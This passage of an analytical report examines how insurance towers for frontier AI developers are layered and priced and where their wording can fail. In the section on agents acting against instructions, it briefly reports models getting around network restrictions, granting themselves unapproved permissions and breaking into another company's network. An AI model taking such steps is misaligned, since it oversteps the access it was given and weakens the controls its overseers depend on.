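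The added terms can undo some of that. Barnes & Thornburg's *Five tips for building a better insurance coverage tower* warns that a primary insurer may have a duty to defend the policyholder in court while an insurer above it has only agreed to reimburse legal costs, which can give less protection. Reed Smith's *Practical steps for managing complex insurance towers* adds that policies in one tower may fall under different countries' laws and courts. A developer could therefore win a dispute over a word's meaning in New York and lose the same dispute in London.

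AI exclusions make these differences more expensive. Suppose only the middle insurers exclude losses from cyberattacks carried out with the developer's model. A criminal then uses the model in an attack that causes $700m of damage, and a court holds the developer liable. The primary layer pays $100m and the middle layer pays nothing. If the top insurers accept that the developer can pay the missing $300m itself, they pay $200m and the developer pays $400m. If they insist that the middle insurers must pay first, the developer pays $600m. If the middle layer had covered the attack too, the developer would have paid $100m.

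Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* describes insurers narrowing cover through revised definitions and standard forms, which are harder to spot than an exclusion with "AI" in its title. It also describes policyholders facing competing exclusions in the same tower. PropertyCasualty360 advises buyers to negotiate terms that keep the excess policies consistent with any AI-related change to the primary policy. This is sound advice, but an excess insurer may resist it when the primary lead has agreed to cover more than usual.

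Fenwick also suggests difference-in-conditions cover, which pays for losses that another policy leaves unpaid because of an exclusion or a low limit. The developer could buy it from its own captive. But the captive would need reinsurers to pass on any of a $300m loss, and those reinsurers would presumably have the same worries as the middle insurers.

### When a lower insurer does not pay in full

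An excess insurer owes nothing until the layers beneath it are exhausted. Nobody disputes that a layer is exhausted once its insurer has paid the full limit. But policyholders often settle with a lower insurer for less than the limit to avoid years of litigation over whether the policy covers the loss, and exhaustion can then be disputed.

The leading case for policyholders is *Zeig v. Massachusetts Bonding*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1928. As Law360 recounts, Zeig had a $5,000 excess burglary policy on top of three others totaling $15,000. He settled with the lower insurers for $6,000 and claimed on the excess policy for the part of his loss above $15,000. The excess insurer objected that the lower policies had not paid in full. The court sided with Zeig, who had to bear the $9,000 gap himself but kept his excess cover. O'Connor's *Caveat Settlor* says that courts followed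 this decision for eight decades before several began to give more weight to the wording of the excess policy.

One of the best-known defeats for a policyholder is the California Court of Appeal's *Qualcomm v. Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's* (2008). Employees had sued the chip company Qualcomm over stock options. Its primary insurer, whose limit was $20m, paid $16m in return for a release from further obligations. Qualcomm then sought more than $9m from the Lloyd's underwriters who had sold it the next $20m of cover. Their policy made them liable only after the insurer below had "paid or have been held liable to pay the full amount" of its limit. The court applied those words literally rather than override them to encourage settlements, and ruled that the underwriters owed nothing.

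*Zeig* seems to me the fairer result where the policy leaves any doubt. The excess insurer pays only the part of the loss above its attachment point, so a discount the policyholder gives a lower insurer costs it nothing. Insurers reasonably reply that a primary insurer paying its full limit has tested the claim with its own money, while a discount may be a sign that the claim was weak. But an excess insurer can investigate the claim itself, and it would be odd for it to avoid paying a genuine loss of hundreds of millions because of a small compromise with an insurer below it.

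Suppose the example developer has a $350m loss, and its primary insurers, who dispute part of it, offer $80m instead of $100m. The developer accepts. Under the rule in *Zeig*, it still collects $150m from the middle layer and pays $120m itself. Under wording like Qualcomm's, the middle insurers owe nothing, so the developer loses that $150m as well and pays $270m.

The danger is greater with twelve insurers on the primary layer, because any follower might hold out for a discount on its $7.7m share. If the developer gave in, the middle insurers could argue that the layer beneath them had not paid in full. Bradley, Brownell and colleagues (2021) note in *Can You Climb the Excess Tower* that American states still differ on how to treat settlements below the limit, so the developer would be unwise to rely on the courts. It should ask for wording under which a payment by anyone, including itself,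 counts towards exhausting the layer.

Insolvency is a little simpler, because excess policies often deal with it expressly. Qualcomm's policy treated the company as self-insured for any amount that an insolvent primary insurer failed to pay. The excess insurer would not "drop down" to fill the gap, but it would still pay above its own attachment point. So if the primary insurer had paid only the same $16m because it had gone bankrupt, Qualcomm would apparently have kept its excess cover. Under such a clause, if every primary insurer in the example failed before a $350m loss, the developer would pay the first $200m and the middle layer would pay its usual $150m.

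### A tower after the Deepwater Horizon spill

In April 2010 an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig. BP owned the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Cameron International had made the blowout preventer, the device on the wellhead that should have sealed the well. Cameron's position was similar to that of a frontier developer whose model fails in someone else's product. It had sold a component to Transocean, which was using it to work for BP, and became a defendant in litigation with more than 100,000 claimants.

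Cameron had a $500m tower. *Cameron Int'l Corp. v. Liberty Ins. Underwriters, Inc* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2014) sets out its layers, leaving aside a $3m policy at the bottom for which Cameron itself was responsible. The last column shows each layer's share of the $250m settlement that Cameron reached with BP in December 2011.

| Insurer | Part of the loss covered | Limit | Paid towards the settlement |
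|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois National | First $25m | $25m | $25m |
| ACE American | $25m to $50m | $25m | $25m |
| XLIC | $50m to $100m | $50m | $50m |
| Liberty | $100m to $150m | $50m | Nothing (Cameron paid $50m) |
| Six further policies | $150m to $500m | $350m | $100m |

Liberty refused because Cameron might have had a contractual right to recover its losses from Transocean, and Liberty thought Cameron should exhaust that right first. Transocean denied owing Cameron anything. BP was threatening to withdraw its offer or raise the price, so Cameron paid the missing $50m itself, hours before a court hearing that might have changed the terms.

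The insurers above Liberty paid even though Liberty had not. If they had all required full payment by the insurer below, as in Qualcomm's policy, Cameron would have needed another $100m that day. Liberty's own policy was less strict, since it counted payments by "you or the insurer(s)" towards exhaustion. Most of the tower adopted the terms of the Illinois National policy "with certain exceptions", and a buyer would want to read those exceptions before a loss. Cameron spent years in court over a tenth of its cover. The district court ruled in 2014 that Liberty had breached its contract, and the Fifth Circuit's *Cameron Int'l Corp. v. Liberty Ins. Underwriters, Inc* (2015) upheld that ruling.

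Other companies involved in the spill had towers of a similar size. Slides published by Louisiana State University list $600m for Halliburton and $177.5m for Anadarko, a part-owner of the well. Bloomberg (2014) describes a $50m primary policy and $700m of excess cover for Transocean, while the company put its liability cover at up to $950m, according to Ryan Dezember of Dow Jones Newswires.

BP did not buy insurance, according to testimony to the Senate Energy Committee, and by September 2014 it had paid more than $28bn for the spill. Cameron's whole insurance tower would have covered less than 2% of that. The richest AI developers may also choose not to buy insurance, in which case the largest losses would fall on companies that no insurer is monitoring.

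### Different insurers in each layer, or the same ones throughout

Cameron's broker filled each layer with different insurers. The alternative is a proportional tower, in which each insurer's percentage is the same in every layer. Brokers often call this a quota share. They also use the term when several insurers share a single layer, as CRC Group's *Quota Share 101* explains. The example's primary layer is shared this way.

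An insurer willing to risk $50m on the developer could put it all into one layer or take 5% of the whole $1bn tower.

| What the insurer holds | Pays on a $200m loss | Pays on a $350m loss | Pays on a $1.1bn loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the primary layer | $50m | $50m | $50m |
| 16.7% of the middle layer | – | $25m | $50m |
| 8.3% of the top layer | – | – | $50m |
| 5% of every layer | $5m | $12.5m | $50m |

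Twenty such insurers could fill either tower. A layered tower can draw on a wider range of insurers, because it has room for those that avoid the primary layer and those that write only that layer. Yet PropertyCasualty360 expects quota shares to become more common in excess towers as insurers try to spread AI losses whose severity they cannot define. This makes sense, because an insurer that does not know whether a $150m loss is much more likely than an $800m one cannot tell which layers offer a good premium for the risk, and it may fear that better-informed rivals have already taken them. If it takes 5% of every layer, it does not have to choose between them.

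The two designs also give insurers different reasons to care about safety. The primary insurers lose no more in a $2bn disaster than in a $200m one, so they will worry most about moderately large accidents. Insurers in the top layer care only about events above $500m, but they may leave the inspections to the lead insurer in the bottom layer. In a proportional tower, every insurer's losses keep rising until the damage reaches $1.1bn.

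That has a drawback, because a proportional tower spreads each insurer's money thinly across all the layers. If the lead insurer in the example put its $15.4m into a proportional tower instead of the primary layer, it would hold about 1.5% of each layer and lose only $1.5m when a loss used up the first $100m of cover. It would therefore have much less reason to prevent the most likely accidents.

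Layers make it easier for the buyer to replace an insurer. If the lead on the middle layer asks too much, the broker can look for another or split the layer in two, without reopening the primary policy. A proportional tower has one main negotiation, and an exclusion that the lead refuses to drop can apply to the whole billion. But no single insurer in a proportional tower can leave a gap in the middle by refusing to pay. Liberty's $50m was 10% of Cameron's tower. If Liberty had held 10% of every layer instead, its refusal would have left Cameron $25m short on the settlement, and no insurer above could have disputed whether the layers below were exhausted.

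PropertyCasualty360's *Quota share arrangements in excess and umbrella liability policies* (2026) finds that quota shares often cost less than layered excess cover, but add administrative work and a risk that the insurers' terms don't match. Collecting payment can also be slow, which Claims Journal's *Complex Quota Sharing Is Creating a Cash Flow Problem* (2026) attributes to spreading one claim over many insurers. A $180m loss in the layered example involves only the twelve primary insurers, but in a proportional tower it would involve every insurer, and they would need to agree in advance who could approve a settlement.

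A mixture would probably suit the example developer best. It could keep its three layers, so that cautious insurers could stay near the top, and require the primary lead to take a small share of the other two. A 2% line on each would add $6m in the middle layer and $12m in the top one, more than doubling what the lead could lose. Followers higher up would then have more reason to trust the lead's work. But a lead already close to its cap would have to shrink its primary line to make room.

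### A sketch of a tower for AI catastrophes

Trout and colleagues' July 2026 report includes a diagram of a "Hypothetical Coverage Tower for Frontier AI CAT" (CAT is insurers' shorthand for catastrophe), whose proportions they label as illustrative. The private sector would bear the first layers of a loss and the government would bear the excess. They also propose a mutual owned by the developers, and bonds that pass some of the risk to investors, but don't say how much cover each should provide. They think private insurers could just about cope with a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars, and they class losses above $50bn as "societal-scale".

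Trout and colleagues take American nuclear power as their model. Conventional insurers cover roughly the first $500m of liability for a nuclear accident, the industry collectively covers about $13bn, and the government is the backstop above that. Conventional insurers therefore provide less than 4% of the private money. The example developer is asking them for twice as much as they cover for a nuclear accident, although they know far less about the risk. Trout and colleagues do not expect conventional insurers to supply most of the capacity for AI catastrophes either, so the lowest part of the diagram is unlikely to be the largest.

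The order of the layers is sensible because insurers already have the staff to handle claims and only a government could find $50bn. But the proposal does not specify the terms that caused trouble for Qualcomm and Cameron. If a public layer attached only after every insurer below had paid, victims might wait years while the insurers argued about an exclusion. Attaching it at a fixed amount of legally established damage, regardless of who had paid up to that point, would be safer, although the government would then need a way to recover money from insurers that had wrongly refused to pay.

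It may be some time before anyone has to draft such a clause. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) rates a government backstop as the option with the most capacity for extreme losses but the weakest political prospects, since no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act. According to the paper, insurers are more likely to set low limits on losses with a common cause and exclude failures at a model provider, while some industries experiment with captives or insurers owned by their members. If that is right, the first real towers for AI will have gaps in their private layers and no public layer above them. If the example developer could not pay the part of a loss above $1.1bn, victims would not be compensated for that part.

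## Writing down which events count, and as how many

Because the example developer pays the first $100m of each event, counting one disaster as many events can leave it paying most of the losses. It can also increase what insurers owe, because a limit that applies to each event becomes available more than once. In a dispute over the World Trade Center after the attacks of 11 September 2001, an extra $3.5bn depended on whether the limit was available more than once.

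### One attack or two

Silverstein Properties, a New York property company, won a 99-year lease on the World Trade Center in 2001 on condition that it insured the buildings. Its broker, Willis, arranged a primary layer and eleven excess layers with about two dozen insurers, totalling about $3.5bn "per occurrence". The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the placement in *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (2003). The insurance covered damage to the buildings rather than liability, but its layers were arranged in the same way as the example developer's.

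On 11 September, hijackers flew two aircraft into the twin towers sixteen minutes apart. Nobody disputed that the damage far exceeded $3.5bn, so Silverstein could collect up to $3.5bn if the attacks were one occurrence and up to $7bn if they were two.

The insurers had committed themselves in July, but only one had issued a final policy. The others had issued binders, short contracts that provide cover until the full policy is ready. The same court explained in *SR Intern. Business Ins. v. World Trade Center* (2006) that the binders did not define "occurrence". Judges and juries had to work out from more than thirty contracts what each insurer had agreed with Silverstein.

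Willis had sent many of the insurers its own draft policy, WilProp. Under that draft, all losses attributable to "one cause or to one series of similar causes" were one occurrence, however long they took and however large an area they affected. Travelers would join the primary layer only on its own form, which did not define "occurrence". Willis listed more than 76 differences between the two forms as a basis for negotiation, but did not include the missing definition. Travelers issued its final policy three days after the attacks, but the court held that the July binder governed the loss.

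In 2003 the Second Circuit ruled that Hartford, Royal Indemnity and St. Paul had provided cover on the terms of the WilProp form, and that two crashes in one coordinated plan were at least a series of similar causes. St. Paul's underwriter had not read the form before committing the company. Travelers' case had to go to a jury because its property policy did not define "occurrence" and the court found that the term had no settled meaning in New York law.

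Thirteen other insurers went to trial first, over whether they too had agreed to WilProp. The jury heard ten weeks of evidence, deliberated for more than two weeks and gave its last verdict on 3 May 2004, according to Simpson Thacher's *Second Circuit Affirms Trial Court in World Trade Center Suit* (2006). It found that ten of the thirteen had agreed to WilProp, including Swiss Re, which had the largest share, at $877.5m. In July 2001 Willis had emailed the Travelers form to a Swiss Re underwriter, who discarded it without replying. PropertyCasualty360's *Silverstein's World Trade Center Claim* (2004) reports that the jurors were apparently divided over whether that silence amounted to consent. If they had decided that it did, Swiss Re would have faced another trial over a second $877.5m.

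The three insurers that had not agreed to WilProp went before a new jury with six others, including Travelers. In December 2004, after eleven days of deliberation, the jury found that there had been two occurrences (National Underwriter, *Insurers Win One, Lose One In WTC Trials*, 2004). Allianz and Industrial Risk Insurers lost even though their own forms grouped losses arising from "one event". Swiss Re's lawyer had thought those definitions gave them an excellent chance. Allianz also relied on a clause that let it combine damage within 72 hours, but the appeal court rejected that argument too, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Insurance Coverage Observer* (2007).

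The Second Circuit upheld both verdicts in October 2006. It saw no error in the different outcomes, because the forms "were designed with different interests in mind" (quoted in Claims Journal, 2006). The sums below use the division of the programme that Insurance Times reported.

| Insurers | Cover per occurrence | Occurrences | Most they could owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen insurers, most of them on WilProp | $2.42bn | One | $2.42bn |
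| Nine insurers in the later trial | $1.13bn | Two | $2.26bn |
| Total | $3.55bn | | $4.68bn |

Seven insurers settled the remaining claims for $2bn in May 2007, nearly six years after the attacks. By then the two sides had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on legal fees and court costs, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Spitzer Spearheads $2 Billion Deal Settling All World Trade Center Claims* (2007). The day after the settlement, SCOR, which reinsured Allianz, announced that it would go to arbitration, arguing that Allianz had paid more than its contract required and could not pass on the excess.

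A broker placing the first billion-dollar AI programme will probably feel the same pressure to start the cover quickly and finish the wording later. The example developer should insist that every insurer on all three layers accept one definition of an event before cover begins. The parties also need to test that definition on imagined losses, since Allianz lost even though it was the one insurer with a final policy in place.

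### When the harm happened, or when the claim arrived

Suppose a flaw in the example developer's model makes agents send customers' money to the wrong accounts. The flaw harms the customers of 5,000 deployers from the start of November to the end of February. Courts hold the developer liable for $800m, or $160,000 for each deployer. Because its insurance renews on 1 January, the developer must first work out which year's policies apply.

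Under an occurrence policy, the insurers pay for harm that happens during the policy year, even if the victim sues long afterwards. If the policy is claims-made, the claim itself must be made during the policy year. E&O and D&O policies are usually claims-made, as the lawyer David Halbreich of Reed Smith explains in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*.

If the example tower used an occurrence trigger and half the harm fell on each side of the renewal, each year's tower would face a loss of $400m. The developer would probably pay two retentions, or $200m, and the insurers would pay $600m. If the tower used a claims-made trigger and every deployer sued in March, the whole $800m would fall in the new policy year and the developer would pay one retention of $100m.

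A single early lawsuit could change that. Claims-made policies often contain a related-claims provision, which treats claims arising from the same or related errors as one claim. If one deployer sued in December, the insurers for the new year could refuse all the later claims as related to it. The developer would then depend on what remained of the old tower's limits and on having reported the December lawsuit in time.

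Insurers will probably prefer claims-made cover for AI, because they learn sooner what they owe and can change their price or terms at the next renewal. They could therefore discover a flaw and exclude it at renewal, leaving the developer without cover for victims who have yet to sue. A claims-made policy may also have a retroactive date, in which case it does not cover errors made before that date, whenever the claim arrives. If the date were the first day of the developer's first policy, an insurer could refuse claims over mistakes made in training any model already on sale. Halbreich advises AI companies to seek the earliest possible retroactive date and never to let claims-made cover lapse.

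### What joins 5,000 claims into one event

Even if all the harm falls in one policy year, the insurers still have to decide how many events there were, and the developer pays its $100m retention for each event. The table shows four possible answers. In the last column, each layer can pay its limit only once in the year, and the upper layers do not move down to replace a layer that has run out.

| What counts as one event | Events | Insurers pay, limits per event only | Insurers pay, each limit also annual |
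|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw | One of $800m | $700m | $700m |
| Each of two model versions | Two of $400m | $600m | $400m |
| Each month | Four of $200m | $400m | $100m |
| Each deployer's losses | 5,000 of $160,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

If the flaw counts as one event, the primary layer pays $100m, the middle layer $300m and the top layer $300m. If each month counts as a separate event, no loss exceeds $200m, so none reaches the middle layer. The primary insurers pay $100m for the first month and, if their limit is annual, nothing for the other three. The developer could improve that result by requiring the middle layer to drop down once the primary layer has used up its annual limit.

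The developer would sometimes want the loss counted as more than one event. Suppose the flaw had caused $2bn of harm. As one event, it would use up the tower, and the insurers and the developer would pay $1bn each. As two events of $1bn, with limits that applied only per event, it would cost the insurers $1.8bn and the developer $200m. The developer would then argue for two events, as Silverstein did, and the insurers would argue for one. The best time to agree on a neutral definition is before a loss, when neither side knows which argument it will need. If the insurers cap the whole tower at $1bn a year, however, they will pay no more than that regardless of the number of events, and dividing the loss can only hurt the developer.

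American courts might not fill a gap in the wording the way the developer hoped. In its 2003 ruling, the Second Circuit described how New York counts events under liability policies. In the leading case, two walls built by the same contractors collapsed fifty minutes apart during heavy rain. The insurer argued that the rain made the collapses one accident, but the court counted two, because the contractors were liable for building each wall badly. Courts look for the event that made the policyholder liable, not its earlier causes. If a judge held the example developer liable for releasing a model without adequate tests, that would suggest one event, but if the liability came from ignoring warnings from individual deployers, there might be thousands.

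The Second Circuit also thought that counting each victim as a separate occurrence helped ensure compensation, because each occurrence brings a new limit. With a $100m retention per occurrence, counting this way has the opposite effect, because no single deployer's losses come near the amount at which insurers start to pay.

The contract would therefore be safer if it specified what makes several claims a single loss. Trout and colleagues observe that the traditional tests, such as closeness in time and place, work poorly for digital harm. A 72-hour clause, for example, would divide the four months into forty events of $20m, and the tower would pay nothing. Trout and colleagues suggest specifying whether, say, similar false outputs traceable to one bad dataset are a single loss.

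Joining claims by model version would be easier to administer, because a developer can usually tell which version handled a request. But it would penalise updates. If the example developer released a partial fix at the end of December and the harm continued, it would face a second $100m retention for the new version, and that prospect might make it hesitate to release the fix.

For misuse, the parties could count all the harm done by one attacker as one event. That works if one gang uses the model to attack a thousand hospitals. It works badly if someone publishes a way around the model's safeguards and hundreds of unconnected criminals use it. In that case, the parties would do better to count all the harm done using that method as one event.

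For the 5,000 deployers, the flaw seems the best choice for defining the event, although it is the hardest to prove. Trout and colleagues warn that without proper technical logs, it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the deployer's configuration caused a loss. An insurer could use that uncertainty to argue that 5,000 deployers had made 5,000 separate mistakes. The developer could protect itself by also capping its total retentions, for instance at $200m a year. Even if each deployer's losses counted as a separate event, it would then pay $200m instead of $800m. Insurers would charge for this, since a year of small, unrelated claims could also reach the cap.

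### Which AI, and which behaviour

The policies must also identify the technology they cover or exclude, and insurers disagree on how to define it. A developer wants a broad definition of AI in a policy that covers AI and a narrow one in an exclusion. The Insurance Services Office's exclusions apply to systems that learn from data and can create content or responses. Trout and colleagues consider this definition workable for an exclusion, but point out that it puts a chatbot that answers and then waits for the next prompt in the same class as an agent that plans and acts for hours.

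Berkley, an American insurer, goes much further in the "absolute" AI exclusion it has introduced for D&O and E&O policies, described in Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026). Its definition of AI starts with "any machine-based system" that infers something from its inputs, for explicit or implicit objectives. A specimen definition in DAC Beachcroft's *AI and Policy Wordings* (2026), presented at a Lloyd's Market Association session, starts almost identically and extends to predictions, recommendations and decisions, so read literally it could include a spam filter. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* suggests that perhaps only the most sophisticated AI engineers could understand Berkley's version. Its exclusion applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI, according to Policyholder Pulse, so a frontier developer that accepted it would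 have little cover left.

Some insurers have defined AI carelessly. Reuters' *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions* (2025) reports that Frederick Mutual filed an exclusion that defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence", and that Philadelphia Insurance, in a filing it later withdrew, defined generative AI as the content that a tool produces.

The words that link AI to a loss matter as much. Bloomberg Law contrasts exclusions of claims "for" a particular loss with exclusions of claims "arising out of" AI output. If an employee made an error after reading an AI summary, a claim over that error might well arise out of AI output without being a claim for anything the AI did.

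These wordings are hardest to apply to agents that act against instructions. Anthropic has told investors that models have got around network restrictions and given themselves permissions nobody had granted. General liability wording was drafted with a human decision-maker in mind, and Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* says it may not clearly cover a system acting without direct human input. The next table shows how an insurer might respond if an agent disobeyed or the developer updated its model during the year, under wordings now on sale and under two common exclusions.

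| Wording | An agent acts against instructions | The developer updates the model |
|---|---|---|
| AI defined by its "human-defined objectives" | Could argue that no human had set the agent's objective | Would probably still cover the model |
| AI defined by autonomy and the ability to adapt | Would probably cover the act | Would probably still cover the model |
| Cover for a declared model and purpose | Could argue that the act was outside the purpose | Could refuse until it had added the new version |
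| Exclusion of "black-box" systems | Would probably refuse | Would probably refuse for any version |
| Exclusion of deliberate harm | Would ask what the developer's staff intended or expected | Could refuse if staff knew the update was dangerous |
| Exclusion of war-like acts | Could refuse if a state had manipulated the agent | Would treat old and new versions alike |

Cover limited to a declared model seems almost useless to a developer that replaces its models within months. A better policy would cover all the developer's models, including successors, and require the developer to notify insurers before any release that crossed an agreed capability threshold. Insurers could then reprice the risk without leaving a gap in cover on release day.

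The exclusion of deliberate harm is more awkward. An agent that escapes a test environment may appear to have acted on purpose, but the exclusion usually depends on what the company's people intended. But an insurer could cite a developer's warnings to investors as evidence that the developer expected such behaviour. A developer should not lose cover for being candid, so the policy could limit the exclusion to harm that named executives actually intended. Halbreich recommends a similar limit for false statements in an insurance application, under which the company loses cover only if certain identified people knew of them.

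It may also be unclear which of two policies covers an agent's misconduct. *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* (2026) announces a joint product in which Chaucer covers cyberattacks and technology failures, while Armilla AI covers AI errors and agents' actions where no cyber event has occurred. An agent that breaks into another company's network, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, fits both categories, so the insurers have agreed in advance to divide a mixed loss by the kind of harm. Armilla's limits are far too low for a frontier developer, but a larger tower could use the same approach.

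### A definition in law

Legislators could settle some of these questions for every developer at once. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed a category of accident called a "critical AI occurrence", an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law might identify such an event by the amount of damage, a particular technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological or nuclear weapon) or the target, such as critical infrastructure.

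Trout would make the developer's liability for these events strict, exclusive and capped, as in nuclear power. Victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless (strict liability), and they could recover only from the developer (exclusive liability). The cap would be well above what the developer could pay on its own, and the developer would have to carry insurance. Trout argues that a cap far above $200bn would do little to make developers more careful, and that premiums would be prohibitive without any cap.

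In the example, injured customers would have no reason to sue 5,000 deployers, and the developer could not escape liability by blaming how deployers had set up their agents. Its insurers could not withhold payment while waiting to see whether someone else owed the money, as Liberty did after the Deepwater Horizon spill. Strict liability would also make it easier for victims to win, which tends to raise premiums, though Trout expects the cap and savings on litigation to help keep cover affordable.

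The proposal would not settle how many events there had been. With a $500m threshold, the $800m loss would qualify only if all 5,000 deployers' losses were counted together, so the statute would need its own rule for combining them. The phrase "easily could have" also invites litigation, because experts may disagree for years about how close a failed attack on a power grid came to succeeding. Insurers could still exclude war or black-box systems unless the law required their policies to cover every critical AI occurrence.

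A public body could decide by a fixed deadline how many events there were, and its decision could bind every insurer. The example developer could get part of that benefit without waiting for legislation if the insurers on all three layers agreed to let one independent panel decide the number within ninety days of a loss.

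## Pricing the layers without a loss history

Once the example developer's insurers have agreed what counts as one event, the lead on each layer has to set a price. For most kinds of insurance, the lead would start from past claims. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 delivery vans, which had 500 accidents last year at an average cost of $8,000. The claims came to $4m, or $400 a van. Insurers typically aim to pay out 40% to 60% of their premiums in claims, according to Trout, and use the rest for expenses and profit. An insurer aiming for 60% would charge about $667 a van.

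An insurer that covers enough vans to expect 500 accidents a year will usually see between about 455 and 545, so luck has little effect on the total. Its past losses are a good guide to future ones because next year's vans, drivers and courts will resemble this year's. An underwriter pricing catastrophic AI liability has no such loss record and could not rely on one for long.

### Why past claims are little help

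No AI accident has yet cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars. (Anthropic's $1.5bn copyright settlement resulted from a deliberate decision.) Suppose five developers have each sold frontier models for four years without a catastrophe. If each developer had a 2% chance of a catastrophe per year, the chance that none would occur was 67%. At 0.1% per year it was 98%, and at 10% it was still 12%. The record is therefore consistent with a very wide range of premiums.

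Smaller failures are easier to count. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish status pages and reports on past failures, which an insurer can use to estimate roughly how often these companies' models fail. But outage records are of little use for estimating the chance that a model will help someone bring down a power grid.

Trout and colleagues include an analysis of public data in which AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage multiplied by about 4.5 each year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%. On these figures, a business whose use of AI is steady would expect fewer incidents, but a developer's insurers pay for the total, which quadrupled. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy and cover too short a period to support strong conclusions.

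The models also change during the policy year. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, which is an eightfold increase over a year. Nobody has shown that the risk of catastrophe grows at the same rate. If it did, an annual risk of 2% at the start of the policy would average 6.7% over the year, and an underwriter who priced the policy on the starting risk would have charged less than a third of the right amount.

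Unsettled law makes the price uncertain even if the technology doesn't change. Suppose an accident causing more than $100m of harm has a 4% chance of happening each year, and courts would have a 50% chance of holding the developer liable. The annual chance of an insured loss is then 2%. If an appeal court ruled for the victims in a similar case, that chance would rise to 4%, and insurers could not charge more for policies they had already sold. Trout cites research on the near-collapse of American liability insurance in the 1970s and 1980s, which found that insurers need the law to be stable, or at least to change slowly and fairly predictably.

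### An expected loss for each layer

An underwriter can still work out what a set of assumptions implies. Suppose the example developer has a 2% chance each year of a loss above $100m, with at most one such loss a year, and that large losses follow a Pareto distribution, a standard choice for losses that are usually moderate but occasionally enormous. The chance that a loss above $100m exceeds $*x* million is then (100/*x*)^*a*. A lower *a* makes the largest losses more likely (a heavier tail).

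It helps to think of a layer as a stack of slices, each $1m thick. A slice pays $1m if the loss goes past it, so its expected cost is $1m multiplied by the chance of that happening. With *a* = 1, the slice at $100m has a 2% chance of paying and costs $20,000 a year. At $200m a slice costs $10,000, and at $1.1bn about $1,800. Adding up all the slices between the bottom of a layer, *A*, and its top, *B*, gives an integral:

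Expected yearly loss = 0.02 × ∫ (100/*x*)^*a* d*x*, from *x* = *A* to *x* = *B*

For *a* = 1, the expected loss for a layer from *A* to *B* is 2 × ln(*B*/*A*), in millions of dollars. The primary layer runs from $100m to $200m, so its expected loss is 2 × ln 2, or $1.39m. For other values of *a*, the expected loss for a layer is 2 × [(*B*/100)^(1−*a*) − (*A*/100)^(1−*a*)] / (1−*a*).

| | *a* = 1.5 (lighter tail) | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.7 (heavier tail) |
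|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a loss above $500m | 0.18% | 0.40% | 0.65% |
| Yearly chance of a loss above $1.1bn | 0.05% | 0.18% | 0.37% |
| Expected loss, primary layer ($100m) | $1.17m | $1.39m | $1.54m |
| Expected loss, middle layer ($300m) | $1.04m | $1.83m | $2.60m |
| Expected loss, top layer ($600m) | $0.58m | $1.58m | $2.88m |
| Expected loss, whole tower ($1bn) | $2.79m | $4.80m | $7.02m |

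Moving from the lightest tail to the heaviest raises the primary layer's expected loss by about a third and the top layer's fivefold. An error in the 2% would change every layer's expected loss in the same proportion. The lead on the primary layer can therefore concentrate on how often large accidents will happen, while the lead on the top layer also has to judge how bad they could get, with much less evidence.

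Insurers would need a very long time to settle that question from experience. If five developers each have a 2% chance a year of a loss above $100m, they will suffer one such loss every ten years on average. Ten losses would take a century, and an estimate of *a* from ten losses would still have a standard error of about 0.3 if the true value were 1. That is too imprecise to rule out either of the other values in the table with much confidence.

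With *a* = 1, every layer whose upper limit is twice its lower limit has the same expected cost, whether it runs from $100m to $200m, $1bn to $2bn or $10bn to $20bn. The average loss without a limit is infinite, so no premium would be enough for unlimited cover. An insurer that suspects a tail this heavy has good reason to insist on a limit, which leaves the developer or its victims to bear any loss above it.

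### The cost of capital

The expected loss is only a small part of the price. The insurers on the top layer must be able to find $600m if a loss uses up the whole layer, and investors who put that money at risk want a return on it. If they want 8% a year on top of what the money earns in safe investments, holding the full $600m costs $48m a year, about thirty times the layer's expected loss at *a* = 1.

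| Layer | Expected loss (*a* = 1) | Cost of holding the full limit at 8% | Price before expenses | Rate on line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | $1.4m | $8m | $9.4m | 9.4% |
| Middle | $1.8m | $24m | $25.8m | 8.6% |
| Top | $1.6m | $48m | $49.6m | 8.3% |
| Whole tower | $4.8m | $80m | $84.8m | 8.5% |

Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for catastrophic AI cover of up to a few hundred million dollars. The example's 8.5% is within that range, though it depends almost entirely on the assumed 8%. Trout doesn't expect insurers to offer limits much above $500m. If that is right, the developer might be unable to fill the upper half of its tower at any of these prices.

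When insurers hold capital equal to the full limit, the disagreement about the tail hardly affects the premium. The whole tower costs $82.8m with the lighter tail and $87.0m with the heavier one. The amount of capital insurers hold affects the premium far more. A company that also insures ships and hurricane damage can back all those policies with the same capital, because those risks are unlikely to cause huge losses in the same year. If the top layer's insurers each held only 20 cents for every dollar of cover, the capital would cost $9.6m and the layer about $11.2m.

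This is probably the best financial argument for a subscription market. Thirty insurers with $20m each on the top layer can each treat their share as a small addition to their other business, while a single insurer with $600m at stake would have to prepare for that one loss. The saving shrinks if the same AI failure would also hit the insurers' other policies. Trout and colleagues warn that if the tail of losses is heavy enough, spreading the risk over more AI policies stops helping, because each new policy adds potential losses faster than it adds premium.

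The same report offers a schematic formula for pricing AI cover. It multiplies the probability and severity of an incident by the amount of usage, adjusts for the system, the sector and the risk of many losses at once, and divides by one minus the profit margin. This suits the businesses the report mainly covers, which build on or deploy other companies' models and can expect fairly frequent, moderate claims. But on the example's top layer, the formula's profit margin would have to be 97% to cover the full cost of capital.

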